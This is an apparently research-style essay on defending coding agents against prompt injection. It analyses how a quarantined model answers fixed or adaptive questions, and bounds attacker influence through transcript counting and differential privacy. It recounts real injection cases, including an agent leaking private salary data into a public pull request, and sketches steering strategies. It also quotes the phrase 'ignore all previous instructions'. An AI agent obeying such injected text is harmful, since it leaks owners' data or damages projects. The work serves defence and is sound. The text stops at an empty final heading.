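# Fixed questions versus follow-up questions when a coding agent queries a quarantined model

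## Background: how a coding agent questions text it does not trust

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit source code, run commands and call other software on a user's behalf. Much of its work starts from text that strangers wrote. On GitHub, a site that hosts code, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) or a pull request (a proposed edit to the code) on a public project. When a maintainer tells an agent to go through the open issues and fix what it can, the agent has to read text written by people the maintainer doesn't know.

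A language model receives the maintainer's request and the stranger's issue as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in content the model will read, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates such an attack. Researchers planted an issue in a public repository (a project's store of files) whose owner also kept private ones. Playing the owner, they then asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, pulled data from the private repositories, including the owner's salary, and posted it in a public pull request. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes a similar flaw in a working project, the coding tool Cline. From December 2025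 to February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could compromise Cline's releases by opening an issue for its AI triage agent. An unknown actor published an unauthorised release on 17 February, presumably through the same flaw.

Developers can train a model to resist injected instructions or put a detector in front of it. Both help somewhat, but attackers who adapt to them still get through. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it and its defences both rely on current language models. They would rather restrict what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text, so that the text cannot trigger harmful actions even when it fools the model.

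### Two models and a controller

The best-known restriction of this kind comes from a blog post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting the assistant into two language models. The privileged agent takes the user's request, decides what to do and has access to the tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, runs the tools and passes values between the two models.

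In Willison's worked example, a user asks for a summary of their latest email, and the privileged agent handles the request using only variable names, without receiving the text of the email or the summary. The controller passes the request to the privileged agent, which responds with an instruction to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1. The controller does this without returning the content. The privileged agent then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email text into that request, runs the quarantined model on it, stores the result as $VAR2 and reports to the privileged agent only that the summary is ready. Finally, the privileged agent requests a message to the user containing $VAR2, and the controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the message.

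The same method works for actions as well as display. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a quarantined model that finds an email address in a document and stores it in a variable, which the privileged agent can pass to an email-sending tool without ever seeing the address. Willison assumes that the quarantined model may "go rogue at any moment", which is tolerable in this design because a model without tools can only produce bad text. In the same post, he called the result "pretty bad" because it is awkward to build and one careless feature that leaks untrusted text to the privileged agent defeats the protection.

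### Answers the agent can read

A coding agent faces a more basic difficulty because it cannot fix a bug it knows nothing about, whereas an assistant can deliver a summary it has not read. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, point out that an agent cut off from the list of issues has to guess at a plausible problem and its fix, which is hopeless in a repository with thousands of files. The privileged agent therefore has to receive some information about the issue in a form it can read.

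Willison's post already contained the opening for this. Its ban covers unfiltered output from the quarantined model, and it makes an exception for tasks such as sorting text into a fixed set of categories, where the controller can check that the output is one of the categories and nothing else. Jacob and colleagues turned the exception into a general method, and built among other things a bug-fixing agent on it. They let four kinds of value cross over:

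- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
- yes/no values
- choices from a finite list of phrases that the application's designer vetted beforehand

None of these can hold the free text that an instruction needs. If the options are "parser", "network code" and "documentation", the attacker can at most cause the model to return one of those three strings, none of which the attacker wrote. The software checks the answer's form, so the protection does not depend on the quarantined model behaving well. Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of any list of values, since a long enough run of numbers could encode a message that the privileged agent might decode.

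Some designs restrict the channel less. The strictest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a software engineering agent converts third-party code and documentation into a formal description of its functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. They judge it unlikely, though not impossible, that an injection would survive the conversion. Chi, in *The dual-LLM pattern in 200 words*, allows a short string where the privileged agent explicitly asked for one, but dismisses products in which a second model writes a free-form summary and pastes it into the first model's context. Such a summary can carry the attacker's instructions because the model that wrote it has just read them. A short string poses a smaller risk of the same kind, so for simplicity, "answer" from here on means only a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a number within a stated range.

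Chi writes for Archestra, a company that makes a security layer for AI agents. Iskhakov (2025), in *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern*, compares the questioning in Archestra's design to Guess Who?, the board game in which a player works out the opponent's character by asking yes/no questions. When a tool returns suspect content, such as the text of an issue, that content goes to the quarantined model. The privileged agent writes a question with numbered options, and the quarantined model returns a number. They repeat this for several rounds, until the agent understands enough to act.

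In Iskhakov's example, an issue contains a hidden order to publish the project's secret keys, followed by a harmless remark about a typo. The agent first asks whether the issue contains a request, and the answer is yes. It then asks which of five types the request is (bug report, feature request, documentation change, security issue, or other), and the answer is documentation change. Two more questions establish that the issue mentions specific files and is not urgent. The order about the keys never reaches the agent. If the task needs a name or an identifier, the system holds it outside the agent's context until the final response is written, much as Willison's variables do. When the questioning fails, which Iskhakov says is rare in practice, the system asks a person to decide.

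Archestra's current product, still in beta, uses this idea within a wider set of rules. According to Archestra's *Guardrails*, every session has a label that records, among other things, how far its content can be trusted. The label starts permissive and can only become stricter. If the agent reads a web page or an outsider's comment directly, the trust level drops. The policy engine then blocks any tool call that requires a trusted session, unless the agent uses a permitted exception, such as approval from the person running the session. One way to avoid the drop is a mechanism called "attest-schema". The agent has a subagent do the reading, and the subagent must reply in a strict data format that the agent requested. If the reply fits the format, the trust level does not drop, because injected instructions cannot come back through that format.

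Archestra bases trust on who wrote the text, and a stranger wrote the issue whether the agent reads all of it or only three answers in a form. The schema check changes the answers' label from untrusted to trusted, even though they still come from the stranger's text. Security researchers call this relabelling endorsement. Here, an answer is endorsed because it matches the schema, which a false answer can also do.

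### Injection and steering

Iskhakov writes that the hidden instruction in the example is "unable to influence any decisions". That is true of the text itself, but the attacker who wrote it can still influence the agent through the quarantined model's answers. The agent decides what to do from four answers, all from a model that has just read the attacker's words. Suppose the issue had reported a serious security hole, and the text had induced the quarantined model to give the same answers, that this was a documentation change and not urgent. The agent would give the report low priority, even though every answer passed the format check and the agent followed only its user's instructions.

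Steering is this second kind of influence, in which the attacker uses permitted answers to change what the privileged agent does, without passing it any instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give two examples. In the first, an agent collects a month's invoices by running a separate model on each file, and that model returns yes or no. Text in a malicious file can no longer make the agent email private documents to the attacker, but it can still cause the file to be counted as an invoice. In the second, a quarantined model extracts facts from résumés, and text in a résumé can cause it to report many years of experience that the candidate lacks.

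They add, about the first case, that the attacker could have got the same result by sending a real invoice. The same applies to coding agents, since people could file false bug reports long before there were language models. Some steering is just lying, and separating the two models will not stop a plausible lie. Jacob and colleagues leave misleading inputs out of their threat model because these do not alter the agent's task. But an attacker gains more from controlling the quarantined model than from telling a good lie, because the agent can ask questions that test a lie. It could ask whether the issue looks consistent, or whether it contains text addressed to an AI. The quarantined model's answers might expose the attack, unless the attacker controls that model, in which case it will report that nothing is wrong.

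Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, draw nearly the same line in more formal terms. What they call instruction integrity requires that every action trace back to an instruction from the real user. Judgment integrity requires that untrusted data not distort the agent's decisions. They write *J(q, d)* for the decision that an agent reaches on a user's query *q* after reading data *d*, and demand that

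*J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*

for every insertion *δ* that would not change the answer of a correct reasoner, such as a line of self-praise in a paper under review. Of CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that builds on Willison's pattern, they judge that it fully enforces the first property and does not solve the second. Steering is somewhat wider than a breach of their second property. A fabricated error message in a bug report would mislead a correct reasoner as well, so the equation does not forbid it, and it steers the agent all the same.

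How much the quarantined model's answers can influence an agent's actions depends on how the agent uses them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a dual-model agent whose plan is fixed before it touches any untrusted text. An injection cannot add tool calls to this plan and can affect the run only through the values the plan computes with, including the quarantined model's answers. A coding agent that asks what is wrong before choosing a repair has no such plan. It chooses its tool call based on the answers, so they select among all the actions it is prepared to take.

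### Three ways of asking

An agent can ask its questions in several ways, and a small example shows how they differ. In this example, an agent handles new issues for a library that reads spreadsheet files. It may close the issue, correct the documentation, patch the code, change the version of a dependency, or pass the issue to a maintainer.

With a *fixed questionnaire*, someone sets all the questions and answer options before seeing any answer, and the agent asks every question. For example, the agent might ask whether an issue is a bug report, a feature request or a documentation problem; whether it concerns the file reader, the formula engine or the exporter; and whether the feature worked in an earlier version. The agent asks the third question even when the issue is about a spelling mistake and the question is irrelevant. It chooses what to do only after it has all three answers.

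With a *committed question tree*, the questions may depend on earlier answers, but the rule for choosing the next one is written before the first answer arrives, so a maintainer could check every branch in advance. The agent starts with the same question about the kind of issue. If the answer is "bug report", it asks which part of the program is at fault. If the answer is "documentation problem", it asks which page is affected (installation guide, tutorial or reference). If the answer is "feature request", it asks nothing more and sends the issue to a maintainer.

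With *open follow-ups*, the agent writes each question after seeing the earlier answers. It learns that the issue is a bug report and that the fault is in the file reader. It opens the file reader's source code, finds two functions, and asks which one failed. The function named in the answer relies on an outside package, so the agent asks whether the fault began with that package's latest release. If the answer is yes, it starts to consider going back to an older version. Nobody planned the question about the package in advance. The agent asked it because of three earlier answers, none of which contained any of the attacker's words.

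In a tree, unlike in a questionnaire, questions can depend on earlier answers. Open follow-ups also depend on earlier answers, but no full list of possible questions exists in advance. This is true even if the model always returns the same output for the same input. The rule it follows from answers to next question is then a tree, but nobody has written that tree out. No one can inspect its branches beforehand, and an edit to the source code that the agent consults may change them.

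Existing systems take both approaches. In Jacob and colleagues' method, the designer sets the format in advance. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) relax that requirement in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. Their agent browses web pages with placeholders over the untrusted parts. It can ask a quarantined model any question about a covered part, and it chooses the type of answer when it asks. The agent in Archestra's game also chooses its questions as it goes, and its question about the sort of request makes sense only if the answer to the previous question was yes.

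Open follow-up questions are useful. Nikolić and colleagues tested their system on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, and half of the tasks required information from untrusted text. The agents did about as well as agents that saw everything, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On tasks from GitLab, a code-hosting site much like GitHub, typed answers covered most of what the agents needed, and performance recovered fully once the quarantined model could also return text that the user had approved. The attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, was zero. Those attacks tested whether injected instructions could take over the agent's actions, which typed answers prevent by design. They did not test how far an attacker could mislead the agent by giving false answers to its questions.

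### What the attacker knows and controls

The author of nearly any issue or pull request finishes the text before the agent asks anything about it. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, for example, the planted issue was already in the repository when the owner's agent read it. An attacker can still influence the answers, because the quarantined model reads the text alongside each question. The text can include instructions for answering whole classes of questions, including ones whose wording the attacker never foresaw. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) assumes similar foresight in attacks on search agents, where the attacker publishes pages aimed at the first query and at the follow-up queries the agent is likely to make.

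That attacker cannot see the search agent's instructions or internal reasoning. For the coding agent, it is wiser to assume a better-informed attacker who knows which models the agent uses, how it forms its questions, and what it tends to do with each answer. Archestra's platform is open source, so anyone can study it and practice attacks on a private copy.

In the worst case, the attacker also controls every answer. Nikolić and colleagues assume that once attacker-written content enters a language model's context, the attacker can make that model output anything. The format check still applies, so the attacker can choose only among permitted answers. The attacker cannot tamper with the user's request, the privileged agent, the controller or the project's own code, and has no other way in, such as a script attached to the issue that the agent might run. The transcript of an exchange is its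 questions and answers in order. The attacker's reach is the set of final actions that the attacker can bring about by choosing the answers.

Assuming that an attacker has full control is pessimistic for present-day models. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) reports tests on Jev, a system that picks from a list of declared options and attaches a probability to each. The tests recast 510 attack cases from an existing benchmark as decisions that Jev had to make immediately after reading the malicious content. The original attack texts raised the average probability of the attacker's preferred option by 0.043, and Jev selected that option in only 1.8% of cases. Adding the stock phrase "ignore all previous instructions" to a plain request made the attack slightly weaker. But some decisions were close to a tie from the start, and in others the attacker supplied most of what Jev observed and could shift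 the probabilities further. A guarantee must also hold against an attacker who writes and rehearses a text for one particular agent, and an average over ready-made attack texts is weak evidence about how well such a text would work.

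## Counting the outcomes an attacker can choose between

Even an attacker who controls every answer can only choose among the permitted ones, so the number of possible transcripts is finite. The privileged agent learns about the issue only through the transcript. If the agent is also deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same circumstances, each transcript leads to one final action, so the attacker cannot bring about more final actions than there are transcripts.

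### Questionnaires and trees have the same ceiling

Suppose an agent asks *k* questions with *m* options each. In a fixed questionnaire, each of the *m* possible first answers can be followed by any of *m* second answers, and so on, so there are *m^k* possible transcripts. Ten yes/no questions give 2^10, or 1,024.

A committed question tree gives an attacker no more outcomes to choose between than a fixed list with the same number of questions and options. The second question may depend on the first answer, but it still has *m* options, so there are *m* × *m* possible paths through two rounds and *m^k* through *k*. Changing the questions doesn't add outcomes because the earlier answers determine which question comes next, so anyone with the tree and the list of answers can reconstruct the whole transcript. The total is lower if some branches end early.

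Open follow-up questions have the same limit if the agent is deterministic. The user's request and the project's code stay the same during an exchange, so each series of answers leads to one particular next question, and the tree of possible exchanges has at most *m^k* endings. Most real agents are partly random because language models usually pick their words partly at random, but we can treat all the random numbers as drawn before the exchange begins. Each draw then produces one tree, and the attacker can only choose a path through that tree.

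Counting the transcripts of an uneven tree starts at its ends. A finished exchange counts as one, and the count at each question is the sum of the counts that follow each of its answers. Iskhakov's example has four questions, with two, five, two and two options. If the agent always asks all four, there are 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 transcripts. If a "no" to the first question (does the issue contain a request?) ends the exchange, there are 1 + 5 × 2 × 2 = 21. Elsewhere in the post, Iskhakov gives a yes/no question a third option, "Other". If all three yes/no questions had that option, asking all four questions would give 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 135 transcripts.

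The number of transcripts can be well above the number of outcomes an attacker can choose between. For the spreadsheet library, the questionnaire about the kind of issue, the part of the program and the earlier version has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 transcripts. The tree has only seven: three for bug reports, three for documentation problems and one for feature requests. Yet the tree gives the attacker a choice that the questionnaire doesn't, because it asks which page of the documentation is wrong. The attacker can use that question to choose whether the agent edits the installation guide, the tutorial or the reference, while the questionnaire only lets the attacker get the agent to edit the documentation. Adding the page question to the questionnaire would give the attacker the same choice, and would raise the count to 54. (The theory of query complexity deals with how many fixed questions it takes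 to replace a tree.) Fewer follow-up questions are irrelevant to what the agent does, so more of the tree's transcripts are likely to end in different actions.

### Influence in bits

Researchers counted outcomes this way before coding agents existed. In 2009, Newsome, McCamant and Song built a tool that estimates how much influence an attacker has over a running program. According to Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity*, the tool takes the logarithm of the number of outputs the program could produce. A base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits, so 1,024 possible outputs correspond to 10 bits and 40 to about 5.3.

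Clarkson and Schneider's own measure, contamination, is the amount of information a trusted user could learn about untrusted inputs by observing the trusted inputs and outputs. It is the reverse of leakage, the flow of secret inputs into public outputs. They report that for a single run the two measures agree if the program is deterministic and every input is either under the attacker's control or a fixed constant. A deterministic agent meets these conditions in the worst case, where the attacker chooses the answers and everything else stays constant. The attacker's influence on the final action is then at most *k* log₂ *m* bits, whether or not the questions depend on earlier answers.

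They also consider a user who runs the same program several times. The attacker picks a hidden number at the start. On each run, the user supplies a number that marks certain bit positions, and the program reveals the hidden bits at those positions. The user first marks the last bit, then the last two. Counted separately, the runs reveal one bit and two bits, but together they reveal only two, because the second run repeats the bit revealed by the first.

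When a coding agent asks overlapping questions, the overlap reduces the number of outcomes an attacker can choose between only if the answers have to agree with each other. In Clarkson and Schneider's program, the attacker picks the number once and the program computes correctly from then on. A quarantined model under the attacker's control, however, can call an issue a documentation change and then deny it in the next answer. A five-option question about the type of issue, followed by "Is it a documentation change?", has ten possible transcripts, only five of which are consistent. A controller that rejected contradictions would reduce the count to five, but it would need information about which questions overlap. A designer can work this out in advance for a fixed questionnaire but not for questions the agent has just made up.

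Clarkson and Schneider also measure suppression, which is the loss of information that should have reached the output. Suppression may be all an attacker wants, for instance when commenting on somebody else's report of a security hole. In the shorter version of Iskhakov's exchange, a false "no" to the first question is only one of 21 transcripts, but it keeps the agent from learning the type of request, whether it mentions files and whether it is urgent. One false bit can therefore suppress several true ones. A tree that ends early on some answers makes this easier, because in a fixed questionnaire the attacker would have to falsify the later answers as well.

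The number of bits an attacker controls is a poor guide to harm. Clarkson and Schneider note that contamination concerns only how much untrusted information is in the output, not what the user does with it. Suppose an agent asks whether an attacker's pull request deals with the reviewer's last objection, and merges it if the answer is yes. That one-bit answer decides whether the attacker's code enters the project. An agent that can only attach labels to issues, in 1,024 combinations, gives the attacker ten bits but little ability to do harm.

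The same problem arises with a newer way of measuring influence. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly a stretch of text affects a language model's output. In its example, an agent screens a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The estimated influence is 82 bits for the instruction and 27 bits for the system prompt, which contains the real hiring criteria. These figures reflect how the output shifts under small changes to the model's numerical representation of the text, so they aren't comparable with a count of transcripts. But much of the harm in the example, the recommendation of an unqualified candidate, would take only a single "yes". A maintainer can use the count to see how many outcomes to check, but whether the agent is safe depends on what it does in each of them.

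### More questions, wider questions and more rounds

With the same number of rounds and options, follow-ups leave the number of transcripts unchanged but greatly increase the number of questions the agent might ask. There is one possible question in the first round, *m* in the second, *m²* in the third, and so on up to *m*^(*k* − 1) in the last. The total is

1 + *m* + *m²* + … + *m*^(*k* − 1) = (*m^k* − 1)/(*m* − 1).

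If the agent chooses each follow-up based on the earlier answers, a ten-step yes/no exchange has 1,023 possible questions, compared with ten in a fixed questionnaire. The agent still asks only ten in any one exchange, but the attacker can influence which ten.

Suppose one question in a hundred has a flaw the attacker can use, such as a false assumption about the code that makes every answer misleading. Ten fixed questions then have about a 10% chance of containing a flawed one. A tree of 1,023 questions will contain about ten flawed ones, and an attacker who knows the tree can reach any of them by choosing the answers that lead there. A maintainer can read ten questions carefully in a few minutes but is unlikely to read a thousand as carefully.

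A program can do some of this checking. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) counts an agent's tool calls much as one would count answers. Software between the model and its tools recognises a declared set of capabilities and treats any other request as a single extra symbol. Ten capabilities and eight calls therefore give 11^8 possible sequences, about 214 million, which Metere considers few enough to check exhaustively. A maintainer could check a committed question tree the same way, looking for paths that end in a forbidden action.

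With open follow-ups, the maintainer has no written tree to search and would have to run the agent on every possible series of answers. Ten yes/no rounds would take 1,023 runs to find the questions and another 1,024 to find the final actions. This is feasible, but the result holds only for one deterministic agent, one user request and one state of the code.

So far every question has had the same number of options, but with real agents the number can vary. An agent that sets the answer format itself, as in Archestra's current product, also chooses how many answers are possible. Five questions with four options each have 4^5 = 1,024 possible outcomes, while two questions, one asking for a file among 2,000 and one for a line among 5,000, have 2,000 × 5,000 = 10 million.

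An attacker can steer the agent towards questions with more possible answers. If the agent asks for a file and a line only after hearing that the issue is a bug report, the attacker will make the quarantined model answer "bug report", whatever the issue is about. In an uneven tree of questions, the widest branch contains nearly all the possible outcomes. The short strings that Chi allows have even more possible values. A string of 20 lower-case letters has 26^20, or about 94 bits.

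Questions often need many options, since an agent that is going to fix a bug has to know where it is. A controller can still limit the total number of outcomes by keeping a running product of the option counts and refusing any question that would take it over a set limit. Differential privacy has theorems about budgets of this kind, where how much each step uses depends on earlier results. A fixed questionnaire doesn't need a running check because its designer can do the multiplication once.

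The attacker may also influence how long the exchange lasts. Iskhakov's agent sets no number of rounds in advance, and it has reason to ask again after an answer such as "Other" or "unclear". Suppose an agent wants three informative yes/no answers, asks a new question whenever it hears "unclear", and gives up after ten rounds. Without the "unclear" option, there would be eight possible transcripts. With it, there are 1,161. In 960 of these the agent gets its three answers, and in the other 201 it runs out of rounds first. Without a limit on rounds, the number of possible transcripts is unlimited.

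The extra transcripts give the attacker more outcomes to choose between only if the agent behaves differently after an "unclear". An agent that writes its own questions normally will, because it tries another approach and the attacker gets to answer another question. This can be prevented by having "unclear" end the exchange and pass the issue to a person, as Archestra's design does when the questioning fails. The count then drops to 15 transcripts, seven of which end with a person deciding. In a fixed questionnaire of three questions, "unclear" is a third possible answer to each question, which makes 27 transcripts, but the attacker can't use it to get more questions.

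### How bad the worst transcript can be

An agent that is safe on average may still be unsafe against someone who picks the transcript. The number of transcripts gives a limit on the difference. Let *N* be that number, and let *p₁*, …, *p_N* be the chance that the agent takes a harmful action after each one. (These may be fractions, because the agent's last step may be partly random.) If their average is *p̄*, their sum is *N* × *p̄*. None of the chances is negative, so the largest cannot exceed the sum:

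largest *p* ≤ *p₁* + … + *p_N* = *N* × *p̄*.

The worst transcript's chance of harm is thus at most the number of transcripts times the average chance.

If the chance of harm averages one in a million across all transcripts, then with 2^10 transcripts the attacker's best choice leads to harm with a chance of at most 1,024 in a million, or about one in a thousand. With 2^20 (1,048,576) transcripts, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound can't be improved without more information about the agent. If one transcript out of 2^20 always led to harm and the others never did, the average would be slightly below one in a million, but an attacker who knew which transcript it was would succeed every time.

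The average in this bound gives every transcript equal weight, but tests on ordinary issues weight transcripts by how often those issues produce them, which is very often for some and never for others. If a transcript accounts for a share *q* of the test cases and the overall rate of harm is *p̄*, the rate for that transcript could be as high as *p̄*/*q*. A transcript that never appears in testing could be harmful every time without affecting the measured rate.

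A tester could instead replace the quarantined model with random answers. This weights all transcripts equally if they all have the same number of rounds and every question has the same number of options. But showing with 95% confidence that the average probability of a harmful action is at most one in a million would take about three million runs without a harmful action. If the agent is deterministic and has 1,024 possible transcripts, trying them all takes far fewer runs.

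The bound depends only on the number of possible transcripts, so it is the same for a fixed questionnaire and a tree of follow-up questions with the same number of transcripts. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar bound for statistics. An analyst who studies one set of data in several steps, choosing each step after seeing earlier results, can easily mistake chance patterns for real ones. Suppose that, for any earlier results fixed in advance, the next step has at most a *β* chance of going wrong. If the earlier results fit into *k* bits, there are at most 2^*k* possible histories. Adding up the chance of failure over all of them gives at most 2^*k* × *β*, even though the analyst chose the step after seeing results from the same data.

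In their setting, the data are a random sample that no opponent has written, and the danger is self-deception. The same reasoning still applies to the coding agent, because short answers allow only a few possible histories, and having few histories limits how much the risk can multiply. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage (2019)* reaches the count through a different measure of leakage. This measure never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, whereas the corresponding bound for Dwork and colleagues' measure has an extra term that grows as one demands more certainty.

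Dwork and colleagues also describe a way to ask more questions at the same risk. In one of their methods, the analyst submits checks to run on a reserved part of the data, and most checks return the expected result. Because surprises are rare, a short description covers the whole transcript, so the number of likely histories stays small even when there are many questions.

A controller could enforce something similar. Suppose it has an expected answer for each of 20 yes/no questions and passes the issue to a person at the third unexpected answer. The agent would then act on its own for only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible transcripts, compared with over a million if answers were unrestricted. This suits a fixed questionnaire or a committed tree, because a designer can set the expected answers beforehand. If the agent makes up both the question and the expected answer, an attacker may be able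 to influence which answers count as unexpected.

### Text that works as a strategy

The quarantined model sees each question alongside the attacker's text, so that text can contain a rule instead of a list of answers. A simple rule might be "If the question is about urgency, say yes." A rule can also state only a goal, such as "Give whichever answer makes a return to an older version most likely," and leave the quarantined model to work out which answer serves that goal.

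Information theorists have a model for this kind of exchange. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems (2011)* explains that the inputs can be treated as a single message when they all come before the outputs, but not when inputs and outputs alternate. Inputs may then depend on earlier outputs (feedback), and outputs may depend on everything that came before (memory). *Formal approaches to information hiding (2011)* represents strategies in such systems as "reaction functions" and notes that their number grows exponentially, which makes it hard to calculate how much information the systems leak.

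For ten yes/no rounds, an attacker's complete rule supplies an answer to each of the 1,023 questions that the agent might ask, so there are 2^1,023 different rules. Against a given deterministic agent, however, each rule produces one of only 1,024 possible transcripts, so the attacker has no more than 1,024 outcomes to choose between. An attacker who knows the agent's tree of questions could do just as well with a list of ten answers, but a rule helps one who doesn't know the tree.

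Developers can remove the quarantined model's memory by giving it a fresh context for each question, so that it sees the untrusted text and the current question but none of the earlier exchange. This hardly lowers the number of transcripts an attacker can choose between. For any transcript in which no question occurs twice, the attacker's text can specify the answer to each question, and the model can follow those instructions without memory. The exception is a question that the agent repeats word for word. A deterministic model without memory has to give the same answer both times, so the repetition adds no transcripts.

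Starting each question in a fresh context makes it harder for the quarantined model to improvise. Without its earlier answers in context, the model may name the file reader as the cause and then name the exporter two questions later, and the agent might detect the contradiction. Rules that depend on earlier turns also stop working.

Follow-up questions can undo this protection through their wording. "Did the fault in the file reader begin with the package's latest release?" reveals to a model without memory that the earlier answers were "bug report" and "file reader", and that the agent now suspects the package. A fixed questionnaire has the same wording whatever the earlier answers were, so it reveals nothing about them. In a committed tree, the question in round *i* can reveal at most the *i* − 1 answers before it, or (*i* − 1) log₂ *m* bits, all of which came from the quarantined model.

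An open follow-up question can also contain information the attacker didn't have. The agent may have read private source code since its last question, and its follow-up may mention a function name or list the versions of a package that the project has used. The quarantined model cannot send this information anywhere, but it can use the information to choose an answer.

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, illustrate the danger with a sealed-bid auction. Bob isn't allowed to see Alice's bid, but a flaw in the program lets him set his bid to hers plus one. He wins at the lowest possible price without learning her bid. They call this *mauling*, which means changing an untrusted value as a function of other information in the system, possibly including secrets.

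An attacker can do the same to a coding agent. Suppose the agent asks the quarantined model which of three package versions introduced the fault. Without knowing which versions are on the list, the attacker can write text that makes the model always choose the oldest. The agent may then go back to a version before that one, perhaps one with a known security hole.

Kanniwadi and Myers turn the idea into a test. A program is secure if an attacker who can maul has no more power than one who cannot. A fixed questionnaire with public wording passes when the attacker knows the questions, because a list of answers written beforehand achieves everything a rule for choosing answers could. Open follow-ups can fail if their wording depends on private code. The worst-case count of *m^k* does not show this difference, since it already assumes an attacker who knows everything about the agent and its surroundings.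 The wording matters for attackers who know less, because it lets some of them do as well as if they had known more.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow (2017)* states a related condition on endorsement, the relabelling of an untrusted value as trusted. The condition, called transparent endorsement, is that secrets must not influence whether the program endorses an attacker's value or which one it endorses. A coding agent violates this condition if it asks a question because of something in private code and then trusts the answer. Having the agent pick its questions and options from a published list can reduce the problem. If the list has 32 entries, a question carries at most five bits back to the quarantined model and contains no function names.

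Even with a published list, the attacker's data can still decide whether a further endorsement takes place. *The LLMbda Calculus (2026)*, which models agents as programs, describes these endorsement cascades and proposes the name "robust endorsement" for a rule against them. Follow-up questions produce such cascades because one untrusted answer determines whether the agent asks for and trusts the next. With a fixed questionnaire, the agent endorses the same number of answers every time. *The LLMbda Calculus* also gives two programs that compute the same final value with the same label, although only one lets the attacker's data decide whether an endorsement occurs. Comparing two agents' final actions is therefore not enough to tell which of them allows cascades.

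## What differential privacy says about adaptive questions

When we count transcripts, we assume that the attacker completely controls every answer. Differential privacy is a theory of partly random answers, and many of its theorems cover questions that depend on earlier answers. Computer scientists developed it for databases of personal records. An analyst asks questions about the whole database, and a procedure adds random noise to each answer so that the analyst can't learn much about any one person.

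Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for all neighbours *x* and *x′* and every set *S* of possible outputs,

P[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × P[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is zero, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. A small positive *δ* allows this limit to fail in rare cases. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities before and after the change.

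None of this is about coding agents, but it carries over if the privileged agent takes the place of the analyst and the attacker's text takes the place of the protected record. Limiting how much the answers depend on a record also limits how much the record can influence them, so privacy loss measures how much the attacker's text can steer the answers. The same limit applies to anything the agent does with the answers. Suppose an agent deletes a release after one in 10,000 harmless issues, and the whole exchange satisfies the definition with *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0. Then no text can raise the chance of a deletion above about 2.7 in 10,000.

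An issue usually has one author, so the closest version of the theory is local differential privacy. *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (Pan, 2023) applies it to repeated questions about a single object, with no database of other records to mask that object's value. Any two values of the object count as neighbours, just as an attacker may replace any text with any other.

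### Why the choice of question drops out

Let *q₁*, …, *q_k* be the questions in an exchange and *a₁*, …, *a_k* the answers. The probability of a whole transcript, given the text *x*, is a product with two factors for each round:

P_*x*(transcript) = ∏ P(*q_i* | earlier rounds) × P_*x*(*a_i* | *q_i*, earlier rounds).

The first factor has no subscript *x* because the agent never reads the text. After the same questions and answers, it is equally likely to ask a given next question whichever text the attacker wrote. Now divide by the probability of the same transcript under another text, *x′*. The question factors are identical above and below the line, so they cancel, and only the answers remain:

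P_*x*(transcript) / P_*x′*(transcript) = ∏ P_*x*(*a_i* | *q_i*, earlier rounds) / P_*x′*(*a_i* | *q_i*, earlier rounds).

If the ratio in round *i* is at most e^*ε_i*, the product is at most e^(*ε₁* + … + *ε_k*). This result, that the *ε*s add up across rounds, is called basic composition. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering*, write out the same cancellation for an analyst who chooses requests at random based on earlier outputs. The *δ*s also add up, but the proof is longer.

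The bound is therefore the same for a fixed questionnaire, a committed question tree and open follow-ups, provided each round has the same limit on privacy loss. A fixed questionnaire can reach this bound. Pan considers asking the same yes/no question *k* times, where each answer is correct with probability *p*. A transcript of *k* yeses is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely under one value of the object as under the other, which equals the basic bound.

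The question factors cancel only if the agent has no other access to the text. If it also sees the issue's title, or an error message that quotes the issue, its next question may depend directly on the attacker's words. The limit on each answer must also hold for every question the agent might ask at that point. Nobody can check open follow-up questions one by one, so the controller would have to add the noise itself after the quarantined model answers, whatever the question.

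### Fifty small costs

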